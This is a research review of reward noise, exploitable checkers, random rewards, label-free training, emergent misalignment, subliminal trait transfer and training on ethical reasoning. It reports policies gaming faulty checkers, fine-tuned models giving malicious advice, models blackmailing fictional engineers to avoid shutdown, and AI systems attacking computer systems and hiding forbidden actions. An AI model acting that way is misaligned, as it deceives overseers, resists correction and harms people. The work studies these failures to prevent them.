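Some models can still learn well when random errors reduce the average reward signal to a fifth of its strength. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training with flips produced about 95% of the improvement because random flips mainly slow learning down and don't change its average direction.

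In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped. J does not explain this collapse, since it was 0.4, twice the J of the successful Qwen run. The difference probably comes from what the two models had learned before this training.

How the flips are grouped also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped the rewards for all the answers to a problem together. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct rewards and to 0.603 with 30% noise, a difference of less than one of the 198 test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same paper's code experiments, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

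The formula for the advantage may explain why. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, flipping all their rewards gives every answer a reward of 1, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Flipping the reward for just one gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6, which trains the policy to repeat a mistake.

With a KL penalty, a weak reward signal can permanently lower accuracy instead of only slowing training. The penalty pulls the policy towards its starting model just as strongly when the signal is weak, so training settles at a lower accuracy.

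### Mistakes that a policy can exploit

Many real checkers make systematic errors, and a model in training can learn to produce the feature that triggers them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. The table shows how many new sums each model then solved on the first attempt, according to a correct checker.

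| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true sum | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
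| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The models learned to get around systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

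Systematic false positives did far more harm, and the harm depended on what the models already wrote around the rewarded word. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary worked solution, so the models could write it and still solve the problem. But rewarding it stopped them from improving, because nearly every answer soon earned full marks. With "python", the models wrote a short program and then made up its output, since they could not run it. Rewarding the word reinforced this habit until they solved almost no problems.

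Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a correct checker assigns to answers containing the trigger. A negative value means that those answers are, on average, worse than the policy's other answers. They trained OLMo 51 times, rewarding a different three-token phrase each time, and four of the runs showed the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Use before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
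|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% of answers | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" were equally bad signs, but the untrained model wrote "reason step by" more than twice as often. That phrase appears in the prompt, and the trained model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rare enough for the model to drop it while learning to solve the sums.

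The policy's initial behavior can also make a faulty checker harmless. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so it learned about as well with the checker that rewarded the word as with a correct one. The checker's fault is a systematic label error, but the policy's inductive bias determines how much damage it does.

A developer therefore can't use the checker's error rate to predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true sum with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

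Using a correct checker at one step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that had stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

The failures Gupta and Joshi collected include some that nobody introduced on purpose. One language-model judge tended to accept answers that merely began like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from a policy trained against it were just the words "Thought Process:".

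Wrong reference answers can also match the mistakes a model already tends to make. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rewarded such mistakes by replacing correct references with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy ended 8% to 10% lower than with correct references and no higher than when the reward depended only on the answer's format. This contradicts *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* less than the titles suggest, because that paper studied random flips rather than the model's own errors.

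### Weak tests for code

Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Around 15% of the solutions that pass these tests fail a more thorough set of about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 exercises, five times with the original tests and five times with the thorough ones.

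The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the models trained with them were only 0.20 points less accurate than the others on new exercises (90% confidence interval: −0.42 to 0.74). About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. In most of the other cases, the thorough tests were faulty or the program had hit a time limit.

Each weak set of tests accepts particular wrong programs for one exercise, so no single habit earns reward on every exercise as writing "python" did. The model already produced most of the same wrong programs before training, and they did not become more common during training. When correct and wrong programs for the same exercise both passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones.

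Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and again found little effect on new exercises. But 400 steps of training improved the main model by only about 2 points, so there was little improvement for faulty tests to reduce. The upper end of the confidence interval is about a third of that improvement. Larger models or longer training might also lead to exploits that did not appear in these runs.

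Developers could at least find the weak tests with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. This count predicted which exercises would give wrong rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and rewarded answers at random. If a coin toss decides each reward, the false positive and false negative rates are both 50%, so J is zero and training should achieve nothing on average. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random rewards and by 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

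These rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so Qwen's improvement must have come from what the model already contained or from the training procedure. This makes it an unusually pure case of inductive bias. Researchers disagree about the mechanism.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability at once. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 60% to 72%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random rewards might then strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned in computer code, which seems to help it solve problems. Writing code also ruined the arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues, so strengthening a habit can help one model and harm another.

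Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. When clipping was on, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. These results make it unlikely that clipping is the main cause.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered correctly 53.6% of the time, while the figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Random rewards may therefore have made Qwen better at recalling answers from pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view and locates the switch from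 reasoning to recall in particular layers of the network.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems so that the model could not recall the answers. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's ability.

Part of the original gain may have come from overcoming the effect of the prompt format rather than from improving at mathematics. Base Qwen models scored much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat format. Training with random rewards mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the accuracy it already had without that format. The very low starting accuracy in the experiment with 40% flips may have a similar cause.

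Chen and colleagues put more weight on the strength of the model. Suppose that c of the G answers to a problem are correct, and count an answer's credit as its reward minus the group average. Compared with a perfect checker, random rewards cost the correct answers an average total credit of

c(G − c)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model loses less. In line with this, a Llama model that had learned from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, but a small Qwen2.5-Math model did not show similar gains.

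The formula explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why any model improves. A perfect checker would give correct answers a total credit of c(G − c)/G, and random rewards remove all of it on average. The Llama comparison does not rule out recall either, because Chen and colleagues note that both its base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of prior exposure to MATH-500.

### Two checkpoints, identical training data

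Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2 7B. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens of higher-quality and task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to those answers. Both checkpoints then trained on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of learner and answer source.

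| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The same number of correct answers happened to earn a reward for each checkpoint, so that number cannot explain the difference. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because the test problems were new.

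With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the single run that reached 80% accounts for over 90% of the later checkpoint's total gain. With the later checkpoint's own answers, at least six runs must have improved to produce the average, so chance is a less likely explanation there.

Random rewards are also too unreliable for practical training. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A developer without correct answers could not tell which runs had succeeded.

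In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training presumably made it more likely to use a way of working it already had.

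Making a model's output less random can have a similar effect without any learning. Egashira and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums with the sampling setting used in training, but 53.3% with a setting that favoured its most probable tokens.

True rewards still helped the earlier OLMo checkpoint far more than random rewards did, raising its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points compared with 4.3. At a much earlier stage of pretraining, neither kind of reward helped. How much a model gains from good labels therefore also depends on its pretraining.

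Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the random-reward gains unresolved. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If Qwen can improve on a familiar benchmark with meaningless rewards, the same improvement under a new reward is weak evidence that the new reward works. A control run with random rewards and a test on newly written problems would make the evidence much stronger.

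### Labels from the model's own judgement

If pretraining already provides the ability a task needs, a model might be able to label its own training examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for labels that fit together. A pretrained model might, for example, label a set of maths solutions as correct or incorrect. The method scores the whole set of labels as

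score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. Calling two different answers to the same problem correct counts as a contradiction. Without this penalty, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises them one at a time and usually keeps only the changes that raise the score.

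Llama models trained on ICM's labels judged maths solutions with 77.0% accuracy, close to the 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority vote of four people, so noise in the individual labels may explain some of that difference.

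Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. But the scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they could not reveal preferences that the Claude models share but people do not.

ICM's mistakes did less harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did worse than models prompted with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are easier to learn from because they match the model's own understanding of the task. That helps when the model's understanding is nearly right, but it would also make a wrong idea easier to learn.

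ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones the model would naturally use to sort the examples. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing at this person's preferences.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods by treating the pretrained model as a prior and looking for the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under that prior. In the worked example, this is a learner with n = 0, whose only error comes from its prior guess. The first claim about cheaper feedback then holds almost by definition, but the total error can still be small.

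A reward model trained without labels can be harder to exploit than one trained with them. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used a language model's own probabilities to train a reward model that finds the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Policies sometimes exploited this reward model, but less often and less severely than they exploited one trained on correct labels.

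Other label-free methods deteriorate as training continues. A policy can treat its own most common answer as the correct one, which works surprisingly well at first. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned nothing. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

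### Ability and values

Pretraining gives models abilities that they do not reliably use, and a weak or even meaningless reward can sometimes bring them out. In mathematics, researchers can check whether the model improved by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Questions of value have no answer key, and a model may consistently apply a concept of "helpful" that differs from the one the developer intended. Wen and colleagues therefore say that people would still need to check how a model interprets the principles it receives.

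The experiments with random rewards don't address this problem, since they all measured performance on tasks with correct answers. ICM's results on helpfulness are more relevant, but they show only agreement with the average human judgement on ordinary requests, not what the model would prefer where people disagree or where pretraining has given it an unusual preference.

Given the difference that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma, researchers could test directly whether coherence is a good guide to the values a model ought to have. They could use ICM with both base models to label the same pairs of answers to questions about freedom, loyalty and family. If the two sets of labels were equally coherent but differed systematically, coherence would be a poor guide. People would also need to judge some of the pairs on which the models agreed, because comparing the labels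 would not reveal a preference that both models had inherited.

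## Small training sets and written principles

Some training uses no ratings. Developers fine-tune a model on a few thousand example answers, or on documents that describe how it should behave, and rely on it to act well in situations the text doesn't cover. Inductive bias then determines almost all of the model's behavior outside the examples. Some models turned malicious after being trained to write bad code, while others stopped blackmailing people in tests after being trained to give good advice.

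### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or told it they were bored. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model gave none. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

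The effect depends on whether the user asked for insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A model trained on the educational version still learns to write insecure code, so the flawed programs alone can't explain the effect. The difference seems to be what the programs imply about the assistant that wrote them.

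Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, such as never to see a doctor.

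The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained it with a grader that rewarded wrong advice. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how to misbehave than a written answer does. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

A language model wrote most of these bad answers, so they might have passed on something besides their mistakes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) therefore also used chemistry answers that people had posted on a public question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning wearing away earlier safety training, whatever the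 new answers contain. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues got a similar result by removing a model's refusals in one narrow area.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A small calculation shows why the user's request matters. Treat the pretrained model as a mixture of a conscientious assistant and a malicious one, with odds of a million to one against the malicious one. Each training example multiplies the odds of the malicious one by

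P(example | malicious) / P(example | conscientious)

Suppose a malicious assistant puts flaws in half of its programs and a conscientious one in 1%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50, and four are enough to make the malicious assistant the more likely one. If the user asked for a flaw, both assistants would supply it, so no number of such examples would change the odds.

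Each secure program shifts the odds the other way by a factor of about two. With these made-up numbers, the malicious assistant becomes the more likely explanation when more than about 15% of the programs are insecure. Real models also have a threshold, though a higher one. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the programs were insecure. Adding ordinary conversations also helps prevent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed harmful advice with an equal amount of general chat data, and five of its six models showed negligible misalignment. The sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

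The calculation leaves out an assistant that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well. This narrow solution fits the examples at least as well as the general one, a malicious assistant, so enough data should favor it. Soligo and colleagues compared the two directly and found the general solution much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, as Zhang and colleagues report. The general solution also consistently achieved a lower training loss, according to a summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*.

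Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. To find the narrow solution, they looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The largest difference in behavior between such runs shrank steadily as they added test questions, so most of it was probably chance. In most of their experiments with different models and data, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more misaligned it became.

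To explain this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (here 2.1 million), and looked for the features that fine-tuning had strengthened. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's internal activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Pretraining apparently gives the model a representation of such characters, and strengthening it is a quick way to make bad advice more likely. Characters who sabotage code but are otherwise kind are presumably rarer in pretraining text.

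The original model also helps determine which questions the fine-tuned model misbehaves on. Zhang and colleagues could use the original model's internal activity on a test question to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers became after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data must account for some of the rest, because different data made the same model misbehave on different questions.

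The broad change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on 120 secure programs, and its misalignment fell from more than 10% to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, although some other kinds of misbehaviour did not return fully to normal. A few good examples can therefore change behaviour as broadly as bad ones, at least when they restore a character that earlier training had established.

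### A preference passed on in numbers

The examples that cause emergent misalignment are at least visibly wrong. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data with nothing wrong in it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
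2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student model trains on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt.

When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the Qwen result, with somewhat larger effects for the eagle, panda and phoenix.

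The trait passes mainly between models that share a base. We can see why by supposing that the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change d. On any input x, their outputs then differ by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) records how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

Δ = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

where η is the size of the step. The component of this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to

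d · Δ = η |J(x)d|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student towards it. For a student with a different base, d and J(x) belong to different networks, and nothing guarantees that the step goes the same way.

This is only a rough guide, because the student learns from sampled numbers and the teacher's preference comes from a prompt instead of changed weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the prompt acts like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns to add the same vector. Consistent with this, the researchers could not make a model favour certain animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, by adding a vector, and preferences for those animals also failed to transfer through numbers.

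The trait can also be an ability. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model on answers to general instructions, written by a Qwen teacher that was better at counting letters. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 44%, and to 60% in a second version of the experiment. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers stayed at just under 10%.

Traits can pass between model families, though less easily than within one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites work in which traits crossed between families more easily through ordinary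 text than through numbers.

Subliminal learning is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues found that it was weak when the matrices that LoRA adds to the frozen base model were very small or very large, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named the wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in at most 1% with its usual one. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. However, many developers use LoRA, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it fine-tuned the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

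### What reading the data would miss

Inspecting the labels can't reveal subliminal learning, because every number sequence is an acceptable answer to its prompt. Even many experts checking every sequence would find no mistakes. The same sequences also affect Qwen and Llama very differently, so the harm depends on the model as well as the data.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) did find one visible sign: the length of the sequences was related to the strength of the teacher's preference. But this was largely a side effect of the teachers' training, which changed the point at which they stopped writing. Comparing models is more reliable. Schrodi and colleagues identified the tokens on which the teacher and the student made different predictions, and the effect vanished when they left those tokens out of training. A developer who receives only the data can't make this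 comparison.

Testing the student is also unreliable, because the tester has to ask about the right trait under the right prompt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model to look for behaviour acquired through emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. This method doesn't rely on the training data. They also find that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had after pretraining, which fits Wang and colleagues' account.

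### Teaching reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has tried to make good behaviour spread in the same way. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three similar tests, which tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The paper attributes the failures of the Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in a dramatic story where a model could act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one test when the story gave the AI a different name.

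The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists temptation. The table shows Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across the three tests after this and other kinds of training.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
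| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of the right action in situations nearly the same as the test had little effect, while explanations of why the action was right had a large effect. Examples of the assistant advising a person who faces a dilemma worked equally well with 28 times less text, even though the assistant doesn't face the dilemma or act in them.

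The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a separate automated audit that covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor Opus 4.5.

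The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. For each example, Claude wrote a user's question, improved it, drafted an answer and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that last step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less often than with no training.

The team also trained models on the constitution more directly. *Constitutional AI* had used written principles to rate pairs of answers, but here one model wrote documents about the principles and another trained on them as it would on pretraining text. The researchers added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which narrated the characters' reasons and feelings. A large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail. The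 improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Documents also taught the facts about Claude's values better than the same content rewritten as chats.

Subliminal learning might also explain part of these gains, which would then come from patterns specific to the model rather than the reasons in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the advice and was trained on it. It wrote the advice with instructions to follow the constitution, which the researchers removed before training, much as Cloud and colleagues removed the instruction to love cats. The poor result without rewriting counts against this explanation, because the model that wrote those answers had such instructions too. But Claude also did the rewriting, and it was shown part of the constitution as it did so. Training a model from another family on the same advice would help separate the two explanations, as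 the human-written chemistry answers did for emergent misalignment.

### How often does good behaviour spread?

Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models as a member of its interpretability team, later gave a less hopeful assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

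The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that generalised surprisingly well, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The direct training on dilemmas illustrates Lindsey's point, as does a gap that Kutasov and colleagues could not close. Models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this persisted even in Opus 4.5.

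Developments since May are another reason for caution. Anthropic has applied these methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, but Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This behaviour may have other causes. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, and that their tests cover only some situations. Lindsey's description seems the better guide to what a new attempt at alignment training will achieve, though the advice experiment is good evidence that a carefully made dataset can do much better.

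### What determines the direction

Fine-tuning on a small dataset resembles the worked example, where a learner with few labels depended mostly on its prior guess. The insecure-code model and the advice-trained model both relied on inductive bias to generalize from narrow training data, but only the insecure-code model generalized badly, so relying on inductive bias is not an error in itself.

How a model generalizes seems to depend partly on what it learned in pretraining, such as the dubious characters Wang and colleagues found or the vectors that carry a love of cats. Stories about good AIs may work by changing which characters the model can draw on. Generalization also depends on the rest of the training data. General chat data suppressed most emergent misalignment, and Kutasov and colleagues got faster improvement on their tests just by adding unused tools and more varied system prompts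 to ordinary safety training.

Examples matter most when they distinguish a good character from a bad one. This may explain why 6,000 insecure programs changed a model's character while 10,000 refusals to misbehave hardly did. Sonnet 4 already resisted temptation 78% of the time. As with the earlier odds, each refusal therefore multiplies the odds of a character that always resists, relative to the existing one, by only 1/0.78, or 1.28. With the made-up numbers for code, about 16 refusals would provide as much evidence as one insecure program. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence of good character than a refusal, because an indifferent assistant would seldom write it.

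If this is right, training a model to behave well should generalise further when the training uses situations in which the model would normally behave badly. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report that misbehaviour in tests fell more when the well-behaved training answers came after an instruction to stop at nothing than when they had no such instruction.

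## Which tests reveal which errors

Noise makes raters and models disagree, but models with the same inductive bias can agree on a wrong guess, so that bias might be harder to detect. Developers also have tests besides checking for disagreement. Every test compares two things, such as two raters, two models, two versions of an answer, or a model's verdict and a trusted one. It reveals an error only if the error affects the two differently.

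The table applies this rule to eight tests. "Total only" means that the test measures the combined error without showing where it comes from.

| Test | Label noise | Systematic label error | Too few labels | Inductive bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Yes | Only if the new raters don't share it | No | No |
| Held-out accuracy | Lowers every score | No | Yes, for familiar outputs | Only if the test pairs cover new kinds of output |
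| Disagreement within an ensemble | Only if members learn from different labels | No | Often | Only where members differ |
| Repeated sampling | No | No | At most a hint | No |
| Counterfactual pairs | No | Yes, for a chosen feature | No | Yes, for a chosen feature |
| Swapping the base model | No | No | Yes, if more labels close the gap | Only where the bases differ |
| Gold labels on the policy's outputs | Total only | Total only | Total only | Total only |
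| Audits | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

### Agreement and accuracy

In relabelling, a second person judges pairs that somebody has already labelled. Random mistakes lower the agreement rate, but a mistake that both raters tend to make raises it. New instructions can expose such a mistake, as they did when Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers. Relabelling can't show how a model trained on the labels will behave.

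Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs not used in training that a reward model ranks the same way as the labels. Random mistakes in the test labels pull this figure towards 50%. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so the better model stays ahead. Systematic label errors can reverse the order. If annotators wrongly chose the longer answer in 10% of pairs, a reward model that had learned to make the same mistakes would score 100%, while one that had learned the true preferences would score 90%.

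If held-out accuracy keeps rising as a developer adds labels, the model was trained on too few. But the test pairs usually omit the same kinds of output as the training pairs, as they did in Tien and colleagues' feeding task.

The errors that an ensemble's disagreement reveals depend on how its members differ. Reward models trained on different samples of labels disagree partly because of noise. Eisenstein and colleagues trained all their models on the same labels, including the same wrong ones, so disagreement mainly showed where the labels didn't determine the answer. Pretraining the models separately also exposed some inductive bias. But low disagreement never proves accuracy, as the learners with ten labels showed in the worked example.

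### Running one model many times

A developer can also give a single model the same task repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues did this to find out whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They split the error on each task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

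The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, including one about being disconnected. There were usually at least 30 answers per question.

For the software repairs, if a model's code passes a unit test in a fraction p of runs, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). Together they equal the failure rate, 1 − p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a model that has just failed a test would pass it on another attempt.

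Hägele and colleagues found that, on every type of task, errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were much less consistent, though about equally accurate. However, a run may be long because the model's reasoning was already confused, so this comparison doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency.

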